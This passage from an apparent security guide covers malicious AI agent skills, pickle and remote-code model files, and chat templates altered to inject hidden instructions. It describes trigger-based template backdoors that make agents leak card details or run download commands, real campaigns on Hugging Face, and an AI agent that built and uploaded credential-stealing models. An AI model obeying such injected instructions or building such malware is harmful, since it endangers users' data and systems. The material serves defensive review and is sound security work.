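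Qu and colleagues also ran their skills through a scanner called SkillScan, which caught 90.7%. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model's safeguards. The researchers didn't test the scanner on harmless skills, so the catch rate doesn't show whether it can distinguish them from malicious ones.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They compared existing scanners, including one from Cisco, with their own system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills they had set aside for testing. Their system combines a file scan, a run in an isolated environment and a model's assessment of the evidence. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested three scanners on skills from collections excluded from its training data. One of the scanners, SkillFortify, had done far better in its developers' own test, published in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security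 for Agentic AI Skills* (2026).

| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, default settings | 91% | 55% (33 of 60) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, with a language model added | 85% | 67% (40 of 60) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their own system | 85% | 8% (5 of 60) |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, local analysis only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
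| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* | SkillFortify | 92.6% | 0% (0 of 270) |

The two sets of Cisco results don't contradict each other, because they come from different settings and different skills, but they show that a detection rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate in another. SkillFortify's developers generated the harmless skills in their test, and they acknowledge that real skills would be a harder test because they often run programs and contact the internet for good reasons.

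False alarms matter because most skills are harmless. Snyk, a security company that Guo and colleagues cite, confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2%. If 20 of 1,000 skills were malicious, Cisco's default settings would catch about 18 of them and flag about 540 harmless ones, at the rates Truong-Le and colleagues measured. Their own system would catch 17 and flag about 80 harmless ones. The false-alarm figures are rough because the test included only 60 harmless skills, and nobody independent has repeated it.

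Scanners also disagree with one another. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on 27,111 skills from the Skills.sh marketplace. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one.

Hidden instructions are harder to detect than hidden code. Guo and colleagues tested skill scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and even the strongest scanner did much worse on prompt injection. Most of the malicious skills were generated, because attackers had published almost no examples of this kind. The choice of test examples can greatly change a scanner's ranking. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, ranked near the bottom on the full set but at the top on skills collected from the real world, most of which used the fake-prerequisite trick.

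### Reviewing a plugin

Scanner results can help reviewers decide what to examine first, but someone still has to review the plugin. The checks of a package's publisher, startup hooks and source code also apply to plugins that contain code.

#### Reading every text the model will see

For a skill, the reviewer should check the raw text of the header, the instructions, the reference files and every code example, because a formatted web page can leave out comments that the model will still read. For an MCP server, the reviewer should connect a test program and save the complete list of tools as the server sends it.

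Directions to install something from outside the marketplace deserve suspicion, especially if the download is a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't open. So do directions to run a script straight from a web address, to act without asking the user, or to read files unrelated to the task. Reading for these signs would have caught nearly all the skills on Koi's list.

#### Comparing the stated purpose with the access

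The reviewer should write down what the plugin needs for its stated job before looking at what it requests or uses. A weather tool needs a location and an internet connection, so one that opens the assistant's configuration file fails the check.

ClawHub publishes scan reports that make this comparison. One flagged an instruction-only skill because it directed the agent to download and run remote scripts, change OpenClaw's settings and restart its services with almost no user approval. Other warnings describe what a plugin normally does. A Snyk report on Skills.sh rated a different MemTensor skill as medium risk partly because it fed stored memories into the agent's prompts, which is what a memory skill is for. A stored memory could contain an attacker's instructions, but that risk isn't evidence that the skill is malicious.

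Some cases remain uncertain even after a closer look. OSV's *MAL-2026-4445* (2026) listed another OpenClaw memory plugin as malicious on 20 May 2026 after Amazon's scanner found that it read the user's Claude Code login credential. OSV withdrew the entry six days later. A mismatch between a plugin's purpose and what it reads is a good reason to hold back the plugin and question its developer, but it doesn't prove that the plugin is malicious.

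#### Comparing versions at each update

Approval should cover one exact version, with automatic updates turned off. At each update, the reviewer compares the new files with the approved ones, including their text. Comparing version 0.1.21 of MemTensor's plugin with the clean 0.1.20 would have revealed a new executable and the code that launched it.

An attacker may change very little in a package. In February 2026 someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline, a coding agent. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the only change was an added install script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. OpenClaw isn't malicious, so the damage was small, but developers downloaded the release about 4,000 times in eight hours.

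The operator of a remote MCP server can change it, including its tool descriptions, without any update on the user's side. The reviewer should therefore regularly compare the current list of tools with a saved copy, and block the server if the text has changed without explanation.

#### What a signature or hash proves

A matching hash shows only that a file is unchanged, and a valid signature shows only who or what published it. Both checks can pass without anyone having reviewed the contents.

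Malware can carry a genuine project's signature, as LiteLLM's October release did. In the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, attackers stole short-lived tokens from infected build systems. OpenSourceMalware found that they used the tokens to republish packages with valid attestations. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* dates the campaign to the night of 11 May. For skills, a signature on SKILL.md also does not cover a web page that the instructions send the agent to, and the page's owner can change it at any time.

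Both checks are still worth making. After the Cline attack, Henrik Plate of Endor Labs advised users to watch for attestations that suddenly disappear.

#### Observing the plugin with dummy credentials

Finally, the reviewer should run the plugin on an isolated machine with fake keys, as with any package, but inside a working agent. The test should include requests that the plugin is meant to handle and at least one prompt containing a recognisable fake password. With MemTensor's plugin, starting the gateway would have launched the malware, and a request that triggered a memory recall would have shown the prompt going to an unfamiliar program.

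The test should use the agent and model that the organisation will use, because one combination may refuse a payload that another runs. Several runs are better than one, since the agent chooses its own steps and may not reach the harmful part every time. Truong-Le and colleagues found that evidence from such runs improved their system more than the file scan did, but they warn that a run without malicious behaviour does not prove a skill harmless.

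The reviewer should also check what the agent refused to do. If the agent refused to send a key to an outside address, and the request came from the plugin's files, the plugin still fails the test.

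## Checking model files for code that runs on loading

Code in a model's download runs while the program is still loading the model, so the model cannot refuse it the way it might refuse a harmful instruction in a plugin. The code can be in a pickle file, which can call functions as Python reads it, or in ordinary Python files that the publisher put beside the weights. A reviewer has to check both, because a pickle scanner doesn't examine the Python files.

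### How reading a pickle file runs code

Python has a small interpreter that follows the instructions in a pickle file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how it works. The interpreter keeps a pile of values, and each instruction adds something to the pile or takes something from it:

1. Most instructions add a plain value, such as a number, a piece of text or a list.
2. An import instruction names a Python function. The interpreter finds the function and adds it to the pile.
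3. Further instructions add the function's inputs.
4. A call instruction takes the function and its inputs off the pile, runs the function and adds the result.
5. At the stop instruction, the interpreter returns the top item to the program as the finished object.

Pickle lets whoever saves an object choose the function that will rebuild it, and the interpreter runs that function whether or not it is harmful. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

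The interpreter carries out each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the whole file is valid. ReversingLabs, a security company, demonstrated this by creating a damaged pickle file. Loading it ended in an error, but the code had already run and written a new file to the disk. Malicious code may therefore have run even when a downloaded model fails to load.

Pickle files rarely have "pickle" in their names. PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, normally saves a compressed archive with a pickle inside, and the archive's name often ends in ".bin", ".pt" or ".pth". Python's startup hook files also end in ".pth" but are unrelated.

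Pickle is becoming less common in new models. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories (model folders) with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. A firm that relies on an older model is therefore much more likely to encounter pickle than one that uses only recent releases. Some recent pickle files come from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so the format alone does not indicate malice.

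### How a repository's own Python files run

Many programs load models with Hugging Face's transformers library, which contains the code for common model designs. A publisher whose model has an unusual design can supply the missing code as Python files in the model's repository. The "auto_map" entry in the repository's settings file, config.json, specifies which files the library should use.

If the developer has set the option trust_remote_code to "True", the library downloads the repository's Python files and runs them as part of loading the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) warns that this can give a stranger's code full access to the system. The option does not check the code, so a developer who turns it on accepts whatever the repository contains.

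This code can run before the library reads any weights, so it makes no difference whether they are in pickle or safetensors format. A malicious repository doesn't need to contain a working model.

### Cases from 2024 to 2026

#### JFrog's 2024 survey

JFrog, which sells software for storing and scanning packages and models, published *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* in 2024. After excluding false alarms, JFrog counted about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. The post says that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bug-bounty hunters (people who earn rewards for finding flaws) to show that code would run. One payload only opened the calculator on a Mac. The count is therefore a poor estimate of the number of real attacks.

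JFrog's main example, a model called goober2, opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's computer. The connection led to a South Korean research network, which suggests that researchers had made the model, though even a researcher's demonstration can harm someone who loads it by mistake. JFrog connected a decoy computer to the attacker's server but received no commands before the connection closed a day later. Users reported another model from an apparently related account as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

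*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that 95% of the models JFrog flagged used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, another framework whose files can run code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a different JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code out of more than a million, or less than 0.04%. These figures are out of date because Hugging Face has since changed its scanner and PyTorch has made its safer loading method the default.

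#### Two models the hub's scanner did not flag

In February 2025 ReversingLabs published details of two more models containing reverse shells. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. The models didn't imitate anything popular, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a method. It had reported them to Hugging Face on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and then improved the scanner. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, but Hugging Face's response supports its account.

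#### Pickle files that fetched a backdoor

*From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7 (last updated in July 2026), describes several PyTorch files that one account had uploaded to Hugging Face. When loaded, the files downloaded and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on these files when Rapid7 examined them. Rapid7 does not report any victims.

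The files were also suspiciously small. Two were 495 bytes and a third was about 1.5 kilobytes, while even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes. One of the files fetched the backdoor from the same Hugging Face account, so a firewall that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would not have stopped the download.

#### A copy of an OpenAI model

On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository had a name similar to that of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, and copied almost all of the original's description. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the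 repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Someone had probably inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy, so it can't be used to estimate the number of victims.

In this attack, the instructions told users to run a setup script themselves, so it didn't depend on a pickle file or the trust_remote_code option. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware also requested administrator rights and changed the settings of Microsoft's antivirus software, neither of which is necessary to run a model. HiddenLayer linked six more repositories to the same attackers, and five of those repositories had names suggesting GGUF files.

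#### Hugging Face's own systems

In July 2026 attackers used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system. One let the attackers run code supplied with the dataset through a loader, and the other let them insert commands into a template in the dataset's settings. The attackers reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had changed any public models.

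Hugging Face has fixed both flaws. Its disclosure is strong evidence that remote code can cause a serious breach, because the victim itself reported the attack. It also means organisations should check downloaded datasets for bundled code as carefully as they check models.

#### Thirteen repositories from an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, about an account that had uploaded credential-stealing models to Hugging Face that day. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent designed to carry out attacks, had built, uploaded and tested the models. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

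The first model was presented as a version of Meta's Llama. Its settings file pointed to malicious Python files, which would run for anyone who turned on trust_remote_code. The same code was also in two pickle files, and the model's chat template contained code meant to run commands. The payload collected environment variables and access tokens, then uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. On a network monitor, the upload would have looked like ordinary traffic to a site that model developers use every day.

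Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine and published its OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog used this leak to trace the models to ARTEX. Five hours later the account returned under a new name with a second model. This second model contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Going by the names ThreatRoundup lists, two were finished models, nine were tests, and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

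A developer using the default settings in current software would have been safe from all three methods in the first model. The transformers library does not run remote code unless the user allows it, PyTorch 2.6 and later would have rejected the pickle files, and transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment. ThreatRoundup warns that some other model-serving software runs templates without that restriction.

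### How scanners decide

Hugging Face scans pickle files rather than banning them. Its main scanner is PickleScan, which labels each file "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". JFrog pointed out in 2024 that users could still download files marked unsafe. That still appears to be true, because Qin and colleagues found 21 such files in popular repositories in 2026.

Scanners such as ModelScan use a denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. The scanner reads the pickle file's instructions without running them and flags the file if it finds a listed function, such as one that starts another program. This method produces few false alarms on ordinary models, but nobody can list every function an attacker might use.

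An allowlist names the functions that a file may use, and the tool flags or blocks everything else. The scanner Fickling uses an allowlist, and so does PyTorch's "weights-only" mode, which has been the default since version 2.6. Many harmless models are also flagged or blocked because they need functions that are not on the list. PickleScan uses both an allowlist and a denylist, according to Qin et al., although both ReversingLabs and Kellas et al. had earlier described it as using only a denylist.

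Lists also can't show whether a particular use of a function is malicious. Some models made with YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition software, need a general Python function that an attacker could also use. A tool that checks only function names must either allow that function in every model or reject the harmless models that need it.

Another approach is to load the file in an isolated environment and watch what happens. ModelTracer does this and raises an alarm if loading triggers certain actions, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. The isolation is essential because loading the file runs any payload in it. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison for this reason.

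Published tests have found malicious files that scanners miss.

### How the tools compare

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools, including their own PickleBall, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. PickleBall analyzes each software library's source code to build an allowlist of the functions that library's models need. It then blocks everything else while a model loads.

Qin and colleagues ran existing scanners on 706 pickle files that they judged harmless, all from popular repositories. They then tested their own scanner, DITTO, on a separate set of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. DITTO follows a pickle file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then assesses how the file uses each function.

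| Test | Tool | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan (denylist) | 10.7% (9 of 84) | 6.3% (16 of 252) |
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelTracer (test loading) | 47.6% (40 of 84) | 0% |
| Kellas and colleagues | PyTorch weights-only mode (allowlist) | 0% | 37.7% (95 of 252) |
| Kellas and colleagues | PickleBall (allowlist for each library) | 0% | 20.2% (51 of 252) |
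| Qin and colleagues, popular files | PickleScan (both lists) | Not applicable | 25.1% (177 of 706) |
| Qin and colleagues, main test | DITTO (analysis of context) | 0% | 0.7% of 959 |

All 95 models that PyTorch's weights-only mode blocked came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. The mode loaded every model from the other twelve libraries, so developers who use those may never notice the restriction. Developers who use flair can't load any of the tested models without turning the mode off or extending its list of allowed code.

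In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% contained at least one model that the weights-only mode would reject. Some libraries, including flair, turn the mode off so that their models will load. Installing a recent version of PyTorch therefore doesn't guarantee protection.

PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. Its developers warned that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, although they knew of no such attack. DITTO had the best results, but its developers also built the test set, so its performance on other models may be worse.

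False alarms are a particular problem with well-known models. Of the popular files that had scan results, Hugging Face had labelled about a third "caution", and Qin and colleagues classified all 21 of the "unsafe" ones as harmless. Users still can't ignore the labels, because Rapid7's malicious files also carried a warning. A warning should lead to a closer look at the functions it names.

The lack of a warning is also weak evidence that a file is safe. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files, about 7% of the total, for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. The rates in the table do not apply to a repository's Python files, because both groups of researchers tested only pickle files.

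### Checking one repository

As with a package, the reviewer should start from the original maker's website or documentation, because searching the hub by name or choosing from its trending list could have led to the fake Privacy Filter. The reviewer then lists every file in the repository and its size before loading anything.

#### Choosing the weights file

If the repository offers safetensors, the reviewer should download only that version of the weights and set the loading software to accept no other format. Developers often leave the old pickle file in place after converting a model, and a program might load it by default. Kellas and colleagues also found modified versions of recent language models that came with an extra pickle file, which records how the model was trained and isn't normally needed to run it.

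If the model is available only as a pickle file, the reviewer should use PyTorch 2.6 or later with the weights-only mode on, and check that the model's own library doesn't turn it off. When PyTorch rejects a file, the error message includes the name of the function that caused the problem. The reviewer should find out why the model needs that function before allowing it.

Kellas and colleagues checked a flair model with more than a million downloads that Hugging Face's scanner had marked as suspicious. They read the operations in its pickle file, then confirmed from flair's source code that these operations were expected. The model was harmless, but they noted that these checks are a lot of work for each user to repeat. For most organisations, finding another model in safetensors format will take less work.

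Converting the pickle to safetensors is another option, but the conversion software has to read the pickle first, so it should run on an isolated machine. According to The Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks*, HiddenLayer showed that attackers could take over Hugging Face's own conversion service and tamper with the models users submitted. Whether a safetensors file can be trusted therefore depends on who made it.

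#### What safetensors does not cover

Independent security audits support the claim that safetensors files are safe to load. However, the format does not protect against bundled Python files, setup scripts, instructions hidden in a chat template or triggers trained into the weights. It also does not show who published the file, so an impostor can use it too.

#### Reading the code and refusing remote code

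The trust_remote_code option should stay off unless someone has read the model's code. The reviewer should also search the organisation's programs for places where a developer has turned it on, perhaps by copying an example from a model's page.

If the model won't load without remote code, the reviewer opens config.json and reads the files named under "auto_map", along with any other files they import. Code that defines a model mostly does arithmetic on arrays of numbers, so it has no obvious reason to read environment variables, start other programs or upload anything. If nobody in the organisation can read the code, the safest choice is a model that the transformers library supports without remote code.

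Setup scripts need the same scrutiny, even if the model's page presents them as routine. The attack in the false Privacy Filter was entirely in its setup script. A model in a standard format should load with software the user already has, so instructions to run a special launcher are a reason to stop.

#### Pinning the commit

A commit is a recorded state of a repository with its own identifier. If the loading software isn't given a commit identifier, it normally fetches the latest version, which the publisher can change at any time. The reviewer should record the identifier of the version they checked and enter it in the software's "revision" setting, so that every later download contains the same files.

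Pinning covers only what is in the repository. The fake Privacy Filter's script looked up the address of its malware on a public website, so the attackers could replace the malware without changing the repository. If approved code downloads anything when it runs, the reviewer needs to save and check those files as well. The same applies if loading one model also loads another. JFrog's 2024 post mentions a flaw in transformers, CVE-2023-6730, that could let a harmless-looking model load a second one containing malicious code.

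#### Loading first without a network or credentials

The reviewer needs to first load the model on the same kind of isolated machine used to test packages. They download the pinned files, disconnect the machine from the network and load the model with the same software and settings the organisation plans to use. Testing with different settings may miss malicious code. For example, if remote code is turned off during the test, malicious Python files that a production server might run would not run.

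The reviewer should record every file that the process reads or writes, as well as new programs and connection attempts. Many of the malicious models missed by ModelTracer read or wrote files in ways that it didn't count as suspicious.

The fake passwords and tokens on the test machine should resemble those on the real server. The second model in JFrog's November case searched for the model folders and database settings of what looked like one specific type of server, so it would have found little on a bare test machine. Even if loading fails, the reviewer should examine the records and then discard the machine, because a payload may already have run.

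Some restrictions should remain after the model passes these checks. A server that only runs models may need to download from Hugging Face, but it does not need to upload anything there. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking such uploads, which would have stopped the November payload from sending out the data it had collected. The server should also hold only the credentials it needs.

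## Checking a model's chat template for hidden instructions

A model can pass every check for code that runs on loading and still contain a hidden instruction in its chat template, the small program that assembles the text the model reads. The instruction has no effect until someone uses the model, so loading the file on an isolated machine does not reveal it. Templates are readable text, however, and Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that anyone who reads an altered template can find the added logic, but that few people review templates yet.

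### How an altered template works

Fogel and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a genuine GGUF model, replaces its chat template and uploads the result to a model hub. The attacker doesn't need to train a model or break into anyone's systems. The weights are unchanged, so testing them can't reveal the tampering.

Each time an application calls the model, the following happens:

1. The software that runs the model, such as llama.cpp or Ollama, passes the conversation to the template.
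2. The template searches the latest message for the trigger.
3. If the trigger is absent, the template produces exactly the text that the original would have produced.
4. If the trigger is present, the template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of that text, ahead of the operator's own standing instructions.
5. The model reads the whole text and answers.

If T(m) is the text the original template makes from a conversation m, the altered template returns T(m) unless the trigger is present, in which case it returns the payload followed by T(m).

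The payload is effective because the template puts it where the operator's standing instructions go, and developers train models to give those instructions more authority than a user's messages. A filter on users' messages misses the added text. The user doesn't see it either, because a chat window shows the messages but not the text that the template makes from them.

Fogel and colleagues needed to add fewer than ten lines, and templates may run to hundreds. An attacker can choose a trigger that the intended victims would type anyway, such as a request for references. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) adds that the trigger can be a date, and that a template can also remove or reword messages. For example, a template could drop the operator's safety instructions from every conversation.

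Updating the software that runs the model doesn't help, because hidden instructions need only the ordinary conditions and text that every template uses.

### What the experiments measured

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model factual questions under four conditions: with the clean template and with the altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". Each model answered 500 questions per condition, for a total of 36,000 answers.

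Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% only when the altered template and the trigger phrase were used together. Adding only the phrase, or only the altered template, changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. These smaller changes rule out the explanations that the phrase itself confused the models or that the altered template damaged them in general.

The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, so the fall in accuracy measured how reliably the models obeyed an instruction in the chat template. Models that were better at following instructions were generally easier to exploit, although Fogel and colleagues say they have not shown that one causes the other. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

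In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address whenever a user asked for references. With the altered template and the trigger together, the models on average included a visible link 90% of the time, a link hidden in the page's code 81% of the time, and an encoded link 67% of the time. No model included the address in the other three conditions. The researchers repeated their tests with three models in four programs that run them, and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Switching to another program therefore doesn't protect users if that program also uses the template in the file.

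#### Agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts through other software. Fogel and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks in banking, office work, workplace chat and travel. With the altered template and the trigger, the attacker's goal succeeded in 69% of runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Unless both were present, it succeeded in at most 0.8% of runs.

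Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. In most failed attacks, it either dealt only with the user's task or reached its length limit before it finished reasoning, so its lower attack success rate doesn't mean it recognised the attack. An organisation that allows longer reasoning might see a higher rate.

A second set of tasks, Agent Security Bench, offered each agent one tool planted by the attacker. With the altered template, Mistral-8B used the planted tool in 83% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B used it in 33.5%. GPT-OSS-20B also used it in 17.2% of runs under normal conditions, so the altered template roughly doubled that model's rate.

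The researchers also built two demonstrations with widely used agent software:

- **A shopping agent** bought two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the wording of the card-payment form, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached the payment form, it sent nothing.
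- **A coding agent** built a web application. In five trials without the trigger, the researchers found nothing wrong with its files. In five trials where the developer asked it to make the application ready for production, it also added a script from an outside address and didn't mention the script in its explanation.

These demonstrations show that the attack works in real software, but they include too few trials to show how often it succeeds. Four successes in four trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 40% at the 95% confidence level. The AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench results cover 3,868 runs in total, so they are a better guide.

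#### Did every defence fail?

Fogel and colleagues write that the attack bypassed every defence they tested. The four defences came with the two sets of tasks, and all work by changing the prompt. One of them, called spotlighting, marks off text from outside sources so that the model will not treat it as instructions. It made no measurable difference in AgentDojo. The other three gave these results in Agent Security Bench with Mistral-8B:

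| Defence | Attack success with trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Marking the boundaries of outside text | 78.7% |
| Repeating the user's task after outside text | 82.0% |
| An added instruction to resist injected commands | 36.2% |

No tested defence was usable. The last one cut the attack's success rate by more than half, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks, even when nobody was attacking it.

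The result also covers only defences designed for hostile text in emails, web pages and tool results, and the template's instruction doesn't arrive through any of these. The researchers did not test controls on what an agent may do, such as requiring a person's approval for each command or blocking connections to unfamiliar addresses. Such controls don't depend on what the model has read. In the shopping demonstration, a network rule that allowed connections only to the shop would have kept the card details from reaching the researchers' server.

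### Searches for altered templates on Hugging Face

The experiments used templates that the researchers had altered themselves. Three other groups searched Hugging Face for templates that someone else had altered.

In January 2026 Splunk, a data-analysis software company, searched the 156,838 GGUF models then listed on the site. According to Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, the search program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which contain the template. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct records, and further grouping left roughly 50 templates for a person to inspect. None was malicious. Some templates differed from the one on the model's page, but only in style and layout or to make the model work with other software.

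Fifty is small compared with the 3,130 distinct templates that Fogel and colleagues counted in Hugging Face's GGUF files three months later. Hodgkinson doesn't say exactly how the final grouping worked, and a rare malicious template could have dropped out at that stage. The search is good evidence that altered templates were uncommon in January, but weaker evidence that there were none.

The developer of a scanner called *Canary* reported a different result after scanning about 185,000 models. The scanner found 24 dangerous templates, 20 with program code and four with hidden instructions. One of the four inserted a link and told the model not to mention why. Its repository had "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment, like many of the payloads in JFrog's 2024 survey. Canary's developer claims there were no false alarms, but also describes the findings as risk indicators, not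 verdicts. No outside group appears to have confirmed the findings.

The largest search took place on 26 November. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published on the security site Malspark, Düzgün (2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories, 226,310 of which contained GGUF files. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious models from two accounts.

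| Search | Date | Extent | Malicious or dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson | January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | None |
| *Canary* | 2026 | About 185,000 models | 24 templates, 4 of them with hidden instructions |
| Düzgün | 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories, 226,310 with GGUF files | 5 models |

The first and last results don't conflict, because at least two of the five models didn't exist in January. Canary's result is harder to reconcile with Düzgün's. Canary's 24 templates may have disappeared from the site by November, or the two scanners may count different things as malicious.

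### The Mir2k and timdedid campaigns

#### Mir2k: a template altered after publication

Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which are modified to refuse fewer requests. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November.

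Both files had a Windows program, which Düzgün calls ollie, attached after the last tensor. Tensors are the blocks of numbers that make up a model's weights. The start of a GGUF file lists where each tensor begins and ends. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the listed parts, so they ignored the attached program and the models worked normally.

At first the templates were clean. On 26 November the account replaced both with versions that added a system message to every conversation, telling the model to begin each answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command program. If the user ran the command, it extracted ollie from the model file and started ollie. ThreatRoundup reports that the account replaced the templates twice that day, the second time so that the command would search more of the user's folders for the model file.

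Loading the model or chatting with it was not enough to infect a computer. Once running, ollie could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. It also targeted cryptocurrency wallets and used idle computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received ollie without the template that led users to run it. Düzgün's analysis shows that only the templates in these early files were clean, although 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, describes the files as completely clean. An organisation that approved one of these models by reading its template, then accepted the update, would have had both parts of the attack.

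#### timdedid: instructions for coding agents

The account timdedid offered identical copies of a small Qwen3 model in three repositories. The files had no program attached. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the model's chat template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window, aimed at agents with access to PowerShell.

The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands, so the same file could be harmless in a simple chat program but dangerous in a coding agent. Düzgün could not recover the script, and its purpose remains unknown.

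The trigger was much more common than those in Fogel and colleagues' experiments, and almost any test conversation would have contained it. A tester who used the model only for chat might still not have noticed anything, because the instruction concerned a tool that a chat program doesn't have.

#### How many people were affected

Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November: 1,488 and 458 for Mir2k's two models, and 482 for timdedid's three. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün writes in the text that the number of downloads is not the number of people. One person may download a file several times, and many people who downloaded the models would never have run the PowerShell line. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

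The count had reached 2,807 by 29 November, according to 黃. KIberblick found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then. It also found a copy of timdedid's model in Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads. KIberblick checked the copy's checksum without downloading the model, and it matched the one Düzgün had published.

That match and Hugging Face's removals support Düzgün's identification of the files. They don't test his analysis of what ollie does.

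### Whether Hugging Face scans templates

There is no public evidence that Hugging Face was scanning templates for hidden instructions by early December 2026. It runs several security scans on uploaded models, but these look for other things, such as known malware and unsafe pickle files.

Fogel first reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, according to his paper *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025). The company replied that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it planned no immediate change. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells a product that detects altered templates, but his account of these replies is not the only evidence for the absence of a scan.

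Fogel and colleagues later uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and removed them after the completed scans raised no warnings. They reported their findings to both companies again before publishing the paper, but neither committed to a fix. In November, according to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k and timdedid files. The scanners also missed an attached program, which should be easier to recognise than a sentence of instructions. One possible reason, according to KIberblick, is file size. Hugging Face's documentation says its malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and a model with nine billion parameters, like one of Mir2k's, is normally larger.

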